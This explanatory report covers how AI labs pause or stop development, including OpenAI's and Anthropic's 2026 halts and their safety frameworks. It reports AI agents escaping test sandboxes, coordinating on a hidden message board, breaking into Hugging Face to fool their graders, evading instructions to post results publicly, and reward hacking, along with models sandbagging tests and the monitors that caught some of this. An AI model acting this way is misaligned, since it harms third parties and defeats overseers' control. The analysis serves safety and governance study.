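# What an AI lab needs in place to pause, slow or stop a project

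## What it means for an AI lab to be able to stop

An AI lab is a company or research group that develops artificial intelligence models. A handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time. Building one takes many teams many months, and a reason to halt may arise at almost any point. A test may show that the model could help with a cyberattack, a safeguard may turn out not to work, or a government may object. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. A lab's ability to stop when it needs to depends on its intentions, but also on practical details such as who reads the logs and who has permission to shut down a job.

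### Where work can halt

Development runs through five stages, and a halt means something different at each.

During pretraining, the initial stage of training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text and other data. The model takes no actions in the world during this time. Engineers also save periodic copies of it, called checkpoints, so stopping the run leaves the hardware idle and loses at most the work done since the last checkpoint.

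A reinforcement learning (RL) run usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to score higher. The tasks often involve writing and running code, so whoever halts the run also has to deal with anything the model has already started.

Testing overlaps with both kinds of training. Staff or outside evaluators check the model for dangerous abilities, sometimes with its safeguards turned down, and the test itself can cause harm. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes one such case in *The Law of Stop*. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke out of their enclosed environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

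Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, and it can begin long before the public hears of the model. Halting it takes a tool away from the people building the next model. After release, customers depend on the model too. The lab can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that outsiders have downloaded. A 2024 California bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". Perez describes this as covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, which leaves out copies that outsiders have downloaded.

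In a *pause*, a lab halts named work and intends to resume it once stated conditions are met. In a *slowdown*, the work continues at a smaller scale or lower speed while safeguards catch up. A *stop* is any halt, temporary or permanent, and a permanent stop ends the project. A pause covers only the named work, so a lab can pause one RL run and go on training the same model elsewhere, or pause some internal uses of a model while its development continues, as OpenAI did with its Astra model in August 2026. Without stated conditions, outsiders and staff will struggle to tell a pause from an ordinary delay.

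### A warning on a Friday night

In an invented example, a researcher is reading logs from another team's RL run at ten on a Friday night. In several hundred of them, the model has found a password in a shared folder and used it to look at machines outside its test environment. This may be harmless, since someone may have planted the password on purpose. She messages the team's lead, who is on a flight. The engineer on call has the system access to kill the job, but his instructions cover only hardware faults, and he remembers that the last person to kill a run by mistake lost the company several days of computing. A vice-president answers the phone and asks how sure she is and whether it can wait until Monday, because the release date depends on this run. Meanwhile, forty engineers are using a recent checkpoint of the same model to help them write code.

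If a journalist had asked the chief executive on Thursday whether the company would stop a run over a sign like this, the chief executive would have honestly said yes. The company has decided, in general, to stop. A single command would end the run, but on Friday it continues because nobody who has seen the evidence believes they are entitled to type that command.

Trained professionals with clear rules also fail to stop. When an aircraft's approach to landing is unstable, because it is too fast or badly lined up, the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing and go around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Presumably most of the other landings end safely, and crews learn from each one that continuing was fine. The researcher faces the same difficulty with odd logs, because most of them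 don't indicate a problem.

AI labs also face their own difficulties in pausing. Raemon (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, examined a plan then popular at the labs, which was to use weak AI to help make stronger AI safe, raise its power gradually, and pause if the next step looked too dangerous. Most of the debate had been about whether the technical parts would work. Raemon's post, on the forum LessWrong, asked what pausing would require of a company. Someone has to notice subtle warning signs, even when they are inconvenient. Managers have to find work for idle teams just when they need to think. Staff who don't know the plan for a pause may fear for their jobs and oppose it. Researchers who disagree can leave and continue the work at a lab with fewer restrictions, in which case the pause would not have stopped it.

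Raemon concluded that a lab cannot speed up now and "pause later" without an explicit plan for stopping that its employees understand and accept. Raemon also concluded that everyone in a position of power, including senior engineers, should see being ready to stop as one of their primary jobs. These conclusions are based on a manager's experience and conversations with people at the labs, not on measurements, and Raemon admits to being unsure whether they will persuade anyone whose experience differs. Still, the mechanisms are ordinary, and anyone who has tried to cancel a project at a large company will recognise several of them.

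### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives a much more demanding account of what a lab needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. AGI is AI whose general abilities roughly match or exceed a person's. MIRI kept the memo private until May 2022. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.

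The memo grades a project on each dimension from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent", though some dimensions have no "excellent" grade. Yudkowsky says he usually just divides projects into adequate and not adequate.

| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Control does not lie with people who oppose the very idea of alignment | The whole chain of command, every board member included, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
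| Research closure (keeping findings inside the project) | Staff accept that some work stays secret | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Strong operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without a nonroutine effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders commit themselves to humanity's long-run good and put avoiding its destruction first |
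| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI does not automatically do as they wish | A technical lead with deep understanding has effectively unlimited political capital |
| Requisite resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

None of the six is called stopping, but two of them come close to being preconditions for it. Command comes first in the memo, and its "adequate" grade suggests why. At that grade, the board would not object if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. Yudkowsky is imagining a stop that the people at the top try to undo. A researcher can't reliably stop a project if the board can restart it.

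A lab's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, so it limits how long the lab can delay without being overtaken. If the rival's speed does not change, a three-month pause leaves a lab that was twelve months ahead with a nine-month lead, but puts a lab that was two months ahead a month behind. MIRI's 2017 strategy text, which MIRI's Rob Bensinger quoted in the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's memo, therefore calls for a lead large enough to "spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures". Closure and security protect the lead, because a rival who copies the work catches up at once.

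A lead, though, doesn't seem to be a precondition in the same sense as command. Without trustworthy command, a stop may not hold. A lab in second place can still stop, but it loses its position, and its stop may do less for the world if a careless rival carries on.

Other parts of the memo bear on stopping less directly. A technical lead with unlimited political capital can say no and have the decision hold. Security matters because a lab cannot halt a stolen copy. Closure can both help and hinder stopping. One commenter under the memo objected that every extra person who knows about the work is another who can warn the lab before it does something stupid. The researcher on Friday night was reading another team's logs, which strict secrecy between teams would have kept from her.

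The rest depends on Yudkowsky's wider views. He expects alignment to be extraordinarily difficult, and he thinks the first AGI project should build the minimum needed to prevent the next project from destroying the world. In his common good dimension, he looks ahead to an interstellar civilisation. Someone who holds none of these views can still want a lab whose board won't restart a run that has been halted.

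The main objection is that hardly any real organisation could meet the standard, and that the memo offers little help in getting closer. Supporters of the memo conceded the first point. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that no existing AGI project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions. Raemon, recommending the memo to LessWrong's readers, agreed that no AI company had adequate infrastructure and asked which approaches were tractable in the world as it stood. Yudkowsky says he has no idea which steps toward the top grade for command would avoid making things worse. He also admits that there are no clear instructions for improving alignment mindset that do not depend on particular people, and says that success essentially requires trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares.

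Because no lab passes the standard, the memo is of limited use to a company trying to improve. The standard could still be right, and if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky thinks, the labs' failure to meet it is bad news about the labs. Raemon's later essay offers a little more guidance. It says a small lab should stay small until it trusts its own culture, and a large one should put someone in charge of changing its culture, with the chief executive's clear backing, and start early. Raemon cites an Iowa hospital group that reported reducing its rate of serious safety events over about eight years, though Raemon admits not knowing exactly what the rate measured.

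### Six questions for a lab

Perez draws on law and on older machines. He objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a device and a single act. He treats stopping as an institutional practice and breaks it into four questions, which he applies to escalators, chemical plants and railways as well as to AI. The questions don't assume any theory of how dangerous AI will become, so a lab can use them whatever it thinks of Yudkowsky's forecasts.

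**What can be stopped?** Perez uses the term *technical affordances* for what people can halt, at what point, how quickly, and with what harm from the halt itself. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, but cutting the power to a chemical plant may cause the release that the operators feared. At a lab, the available stop often doesn't match what needs to be stopped. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

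**Interruption authority** specifies who may stop a project, under what conditions, and over whose objections. The engineer on call had the computer permissions to stop it, but he did not have, or did not think he had, the company's authority to use them.

Perez calls the signals that justify a halt *epistemic triggers*. Chemical plant operators follow shutdown thresholds set in advance by technical standards and licences. For AI agents, Perez finds that the firm largely judges for itself whether the evidence justifies a halt, and that the system can corrupt that evidence. In experiments, models have deliberately failed tests meant to reveal their abilities. He adds that these experiments show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

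**Whose knowledge counts?** *Epistemic standing* means that a person's knowledge counts, and it is easy to confuse with authority. A railway passenger can raise an alarm, which the driver and controllers check and act on, even though the passenger does not run the train. If the vice-president had asked the researcher what she was doing in another team's logs, he would have been questioning her standing. He asks how sure she is instead, which is a question about her evidence.

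Perez writes for lawmakers, and his hardest cases involve several firms that each control part of a system. Some of that difficulty disappears within a single lab. But a company also faces two other questions, which Perez mentions but does not treat as separate dimensions.

Perez observes that whoever profits from a system's continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. Within a lab, the whole company benefits when a researcher is right to call for a pause, but she alone is blamed for the lost computing time and late release if she is wrong. She knows this when she decides whether to raise her concern a second time.

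**Who decides when a run can resume?** Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume. Suppose the researcher gets the run halted at midnight. On Monday the team wants to restart it, the logs are still ambiguous, and the vice-president who had preferred to wait can restart the job on his own authority. If he does, the company will have stopped for a weekend without finding out what the model was doing with the password.

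## How OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026

Between February and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training runs, tests, internal use of a model and a planned release, usually for days or weeks. In July, OpenAI restarted a set of tests before it understood what had gone wrong, and within days its agents were attacking another company. Most of the other restarts went better. Nearly all the evidence about these halts comes from the companies themselves.

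### OpenAI withdraws a model from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone on a problem for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company allowed limited internal use, with monitoring, and saw behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. In one case the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

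OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed cases was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model had permission to kill. That may well be minor on a research machine, but outsiders have only OpenAI's severity rating to rely on.

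OpenAI restored limited access "several weeks" before it published its account on 20 July. It gave no date for the withdrawal or the return, so outsiders can't tell how long the pause lasted. Also on 20 July, OpenAI's investigators connected a break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

The chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins in May, during RL runs for several new research models. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next sign of trouble did not know that this message board existed, or how much it mattered.

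That sign came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic brought the service down. Security staff opened an incident the next day. They closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also happened to clear the messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained passwords and some private data.

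Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, over unusual use of credentials inside the company. Staff began to stop the tests that day, about seven weeks after the internal team's first sighting. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI then imposed a much wider halt. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, it said it had immediately paused frontier model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a narrower way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each piece of work separately, with some still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to its first disclosure that it had also deactivated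 the research model behind most of the attack, encrypted it and closed it to researchers.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI reached that conclusion in hindsight, when it knew what to look for, but it still suggests that the company could have stopped the attack earlier with a tool it largely had.

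Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, have independently checked part of this story. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been set impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. According to OpenAI, they were trying to defeat a check that its version of the program did not run.

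The attack also grew quickly. Of 533 agents active on the message board as it spread, over 90% soon joined in. Stopping any one of them would probably have changed little, so whoever ordered the halt had to be able to stop the whole batch.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which used about $400,000 in credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. They report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they describe. The records contained more text than anyone could read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model, and the investigators say they cannot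 rule out that it misled them.

Their report is good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI stopped them, because the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework, meaning roughly that it could attack well-protected systems without human help. The company slowed work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a White House official's statement that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was acting on an assessment of what the model could do.

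Astra and other cyber-related work now had to run under OpenAI's strictest security rules. By 18 August some Astra training and testing met those rules, but a significant number of jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to a more secure setting. A halt like this also stops safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure setting first.

OpenAI also disclosed a broader pause in its 18 August statement. It had halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned RL run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs continued, and tbreak, a regional technology site, noted that the pause did not affect the models OpenAI runs for customers. OpenAI gave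 no start or end date, but it described the two weeks in the past tense, so they may have ended before it disclosed them.

OpenAI gave varying explanations for the pause. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) similarly reported a broader tightening of standards. In a written statement that day, OpenAI named both the incident and Astra. On 26 August it listed the delay to RL runs among its responses to the incident. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a two-week pause after the incident to strengthen its training systems. These explanations are compatible, but the incident was probably the main cause, since OpenAI spent the pause repairing the kinds of weakness that the attack had exposed.

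OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, saying its new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI had earlier promised to collect more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and on 1 September it published some. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they covered the existing Astra model, while the restarted run was for future versions.

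### The September pause

Twenty-three days after that restart, another OpenAI model, an internal research model in training, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI said a monitoring model had detected this, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news site. OpenAI halted training, testing and internal use of its most capable models.

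NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* says OpenAI spotted the problem on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as counting 11 days between the start of the pause and the restart on 1 October, which fits the later date. If NDTV's date is right, OpenAI paused training 18 days after the incident.

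During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. After July it had cut many of the connections a model might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all the services it had kept. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It then resumed training without live internet access, using stored web pages where a model needs to practise browsing. It said the block would stay until it felt its safeguards were adequate.

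These findings weaken the case for the August restart. OpenAI believed on 28 August that its security requirements were in place, but a month later its own agents found holes throughout the same research systems. The September restart conditions look stricter, because they remove live internet access instead of relying on OpenAI to control it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood said that they too had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI published its account the next day, three weeks after training resumed. The Insider describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI has since introduced for halting model work.

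While training was still paused, OpenAI also delayed a release. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told NPR on 29 September that she thought the delay was a good decision (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). She understood OpenAI to be saying that it had believed the model was ready but was no longer sure. OpenAI has not published a date or condition for resuming the release, so it is hard to tell whether the release is paused or the project has ended.

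### Anthropic's quieter halts

Anthropic's halts began earlier in the year, but the company described them together on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, staff training a model called Mythos Preview saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. The model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training.

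By spring, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which a model trains, faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after staff had fixed them. Training apparently continued with the rest.

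Also in April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers temporarily left model training, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort missed the way Anthropic checked its tests, which was usually only by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards. These checks were weakest on tests that other organisations ran.

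Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office. It found three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems. Another organisation was running the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and had left internet access open by mistake. The earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a further incident from its own testing.

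Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It did not give dates, though the pause presumably began after the review started. The external tests had resumed by 31 August under new practices, including no internet access by default, a check of the test environment before every evaluation, and live monitoring that can end a run.

The company also paused its higher-risk RL environments for "several weeks" while it built a program to detect and block escape attempts. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August. Some environments were still paused pending manual review by staff, and others pending a newer version of the program. These conditions for restarting are unusually specific, and an employee could check whether the company had met them.

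Anthropic barely hinted at this in its public statements in August. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. If "several weeks" has its ordinary meaning, Anthropic's own RL pause had already begun by then. Anthropic may have meant that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's. In a later assessment of the incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

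### The halts compared

Neither company has said who ordered any of these halts, so the table has no column for who decided. The table also leaves out Anthropic's withdrawal of two released models in June, which the US government forced.

| Company and date | What prompted it, and who noticed | What halted | What continued | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Reward hacking, which Anthropic noticed in training | The Mythos Preview RL run, which went back three days | The run, from an earlier checkpoint | Not published | Changes to the tasks |
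| Anthropic, April | A backlog of faulty environments, which Anthropic found | Changes to RL environments | Apparently, training in the others | About a month | A new check on every repaired environment |
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Misbehaviour that OpenAI saw in monitored internal use | Internal use of the long-running model | Not published | Not published | A replay of past failures with new safeguards |
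| OpenAI, from 19 July | The Hugging Face attack, after an internal security alert | Cyber tests, then frontier-model work that could run code or reach the internet | Work without those tools | Over four weeks for some work | Case-by-case review under new controls |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber ability | Astra and cyber work that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met the rules | Past 18 August for some work | A move to a more secure setting |
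| OpenAI, July to August | The attack and the Astra assessment | RL training of models due for release, and the largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and customer access | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger security and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, July to August | Break-ins that Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure | External cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Not published | Not published; over by 31 August | New practices at test partners |
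| Anthropic, around August | The same break-ins | Higher-risk RL environments | Other RL training | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitoring, and manual review for some |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model's internet access, which a monitor caught | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | Agents' attacks on OpenAI's own defences | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring and no live internet |
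| OpenAI, 28 September | Internal test results, according to Reuters | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | Open-ended | Not published |

The broadest halts to model work followed incidents. OpenAI stopped work across many models only after its agents had escaped, in July and again in September. Its August assessment of Astra's abilities led to a narrower halt, and it held back a single release because of the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. The August halt came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, so it is a weak example of a company stopping on a forecast alone. Anthropic's spring halts are better evidence that a lab can act on early signs, although they required a smaller sacrifice than pausing frontier training would have.

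One explanation is that after an incident, people no longer have to argue about whether something has gone wrong. Nobody at OpenAI could doubt it on 20 July. Another is that the labs rarely get a forecast clear enough to act on. It's impossible to tell from the published cases which explanation is right, because companies announce their halts but seldom the warnings they overrule. If a manager looks at some odd logs and lets the run continue, there is usually nothing to announce. The late-May sighting at OpenAI became public only because the attack did. Likewise, Anthropic admitted in a post about past incidents that its staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

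### What the companies have not published

Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, briefed reporters on the August pause, but he may not have ordered it. OpenAI has not published who approved the restarts on 28 August and 1 October, whether its board had a say, or whether anyone objected. In its August account of the Hugging Face incident, it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so the earlier rules presumably left some doubt about this.

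OpenAI also gave no figures for the "great cost and delays to frontier research" it described, so an outsider cannot tell whether the largest run lost a week that the schedule could absorb or a more damaging month.

Some outside evidence exists for what the models did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had noticed it, METR and Redwood examined the agents' records, and the UK AI Security Institute reported the incident in its own tests. The public has to rely on the companies' word that a particular run stopped, stayed stopped and restarted only when it was safe. Their accounts include admissions that a company would rather not make, which is some reason to believe the rest.

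### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, the pauses showed that the labs could stop. No court or regulator forced them to, and they paused the work they cared about most. OpenAI held its largest RL run until it had tightened security, and in September it halted its most capable models while it was preparing a release. Detection also seems to have improved, since a monitor caught the September escape. The AI analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by tbreak, was "very happy to see" the August announcement, though he added that the details and follow-through would matter.

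Critics say the labs stopped late. OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding the earlier trouble, and it learned of the attack after the victim had announced it. Anthropic looked for its own incidents only when OpenAI's became public, and the Casar letter says nothing suggests its systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". Axios pointed out that "neither is stopping", despite the talk of pacing.

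The evidence that the companies acted late is stronger than the evidence that they can stop. It relies on dates that are embarrassing to them, and Hugging Face's announcement confirms an important one. The evidence that they can stop comes mostly from their own descriptions of pauses that they chose, defined and ended themselves.

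## Deciding in advance what will trigger a stop

Suppose the company in the Friday-night example had already written a rule that any run must pause within thirty minutes if the model uses a password nobody gave it. When the researcher called, the vice-president could not reasonably have asked whether the pause might wait until Monday, because the company would have settled that earlier, when no release date depended on the answer. He could still have asked whether the model had really used the password, or whether someone had planted it on purpose.

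The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic was a halt without a trigger agreed in advance. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. US law set no standard for how serious a bypass had to be to justify a halt, so the two sides were arguing about the standard and the evidence at the same time.

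An early rule also gives the lab time to prepare. Isolated test environments can take weeks to build, so engineers need to know in advance which result will make them compulsory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) also points out that once a company has stated how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see if it later weakens its standard.

A written rule doesn't guarantee a stop, of course. Pilots have a clear one for unstable approaches, and they usually land anyway.

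### The parts of a usable trigger

A trigger needs an ability or event that the lab can measure, a threshold, a testing schedule, a named response and a deadline. A lab with no schedule may test a model in March and not learn until June that it crossed the threshold in April. If the lab hasn't named a response, staff have to discuss what to do after a bad result, and without a deadline they can still be discussing it when the model is released.

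OpenAI has published one trigger with all of these parts. Its statement of 18 August 2026 describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

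OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much bigger trigger. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" capability threshold and a "Critical" one above it. When a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber ability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

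| Part | OpenAI's alert rule | OpenAI's Critical clause for cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability or event | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack |
| Level | The highest-priority alert | Success against well-protected systems, without human help |
| Schedule | Continuous, in RL training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Before release, and at development checkpoints that OpenAI selects |
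| Response | Pause the activity | Halt further development |
| Deadline | 30 minutes after the page | None in the clause |

The alert rule is easier to apply because the activity is supposed to stop if the teams are still arguing when the half-hour ends. The Critical clause requires a far more drastic response, but its trigger is less definite. OpenAI does set "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached High or Critical. When a model scores above one, an internal committee weighs the score against other evidence and may ask for more research before deciding. Benchmarks mislead often enough to justify some discretion, but that discretion means an outsider who sees the score still can't tell whether the clause applies.

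One of the self-improvement triggers would probably come too late. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can keep that up for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to confirm the faster pace, its models would have gained fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before the halt began.

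### What the safety frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received 0% if its framework didn't mention a practice and 100% if the text was exemplary, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Their benchmark for stopping was a commitment to pause development or deployment whenever the lab can't provide the safeguards that a model's abilities require.

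The twelve companies' median overall score was 18%, and none exceeded 50% in any of the four areas assessed. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. In the table, "risk analysis" covers thresholds and what happens when a company's safeguards fall short of them.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Wording or revision that bears on stopping |
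|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Scored on version 2.2; version 3 followed in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | "Halt further development" at the Critical level |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | Concrete threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
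| xAI | 16% | 21% | Specific thresholds in the draft, which the final version left out |

xAI's revision is the most troubling entry. The company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's cyber abilities exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The draft didn't bind xAI, and the order of events doesn't prove why the company removed them. Still, a threshold can't stop anything if the company may delete it after a model has passed it.

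Anthropic's score is out of date, because version 3 dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure documents. A company that ignores a detailed framework can therefore outscore a careful company with a vague one. Their benchmark is also deliberately ambitious, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Even with these caveats, the phrase "may consider" leaves a company free to do nothing.

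The law may encourage such phrases. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company's lawyers could reasonably prefer promises that are hard to break. It is still unclear what counts as a violation.

Another loophole in OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The capability threshold stays the same, but the safeguards required for work to continue can become weaker.

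### The Critical clause and GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI published the clause in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Nearly sixteen months later, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing it two days later.

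Read literally, the clause required OpenAI to halt all further development of Astra once the model reached Critical, unless OpenAI had already specified what Critical safeguards would be. This condition is weak because OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards, not finish or test them, so a well-written document could end the halt the day it began. A separate, stricter passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during a Critical model's development, regardless of any plans to release it.

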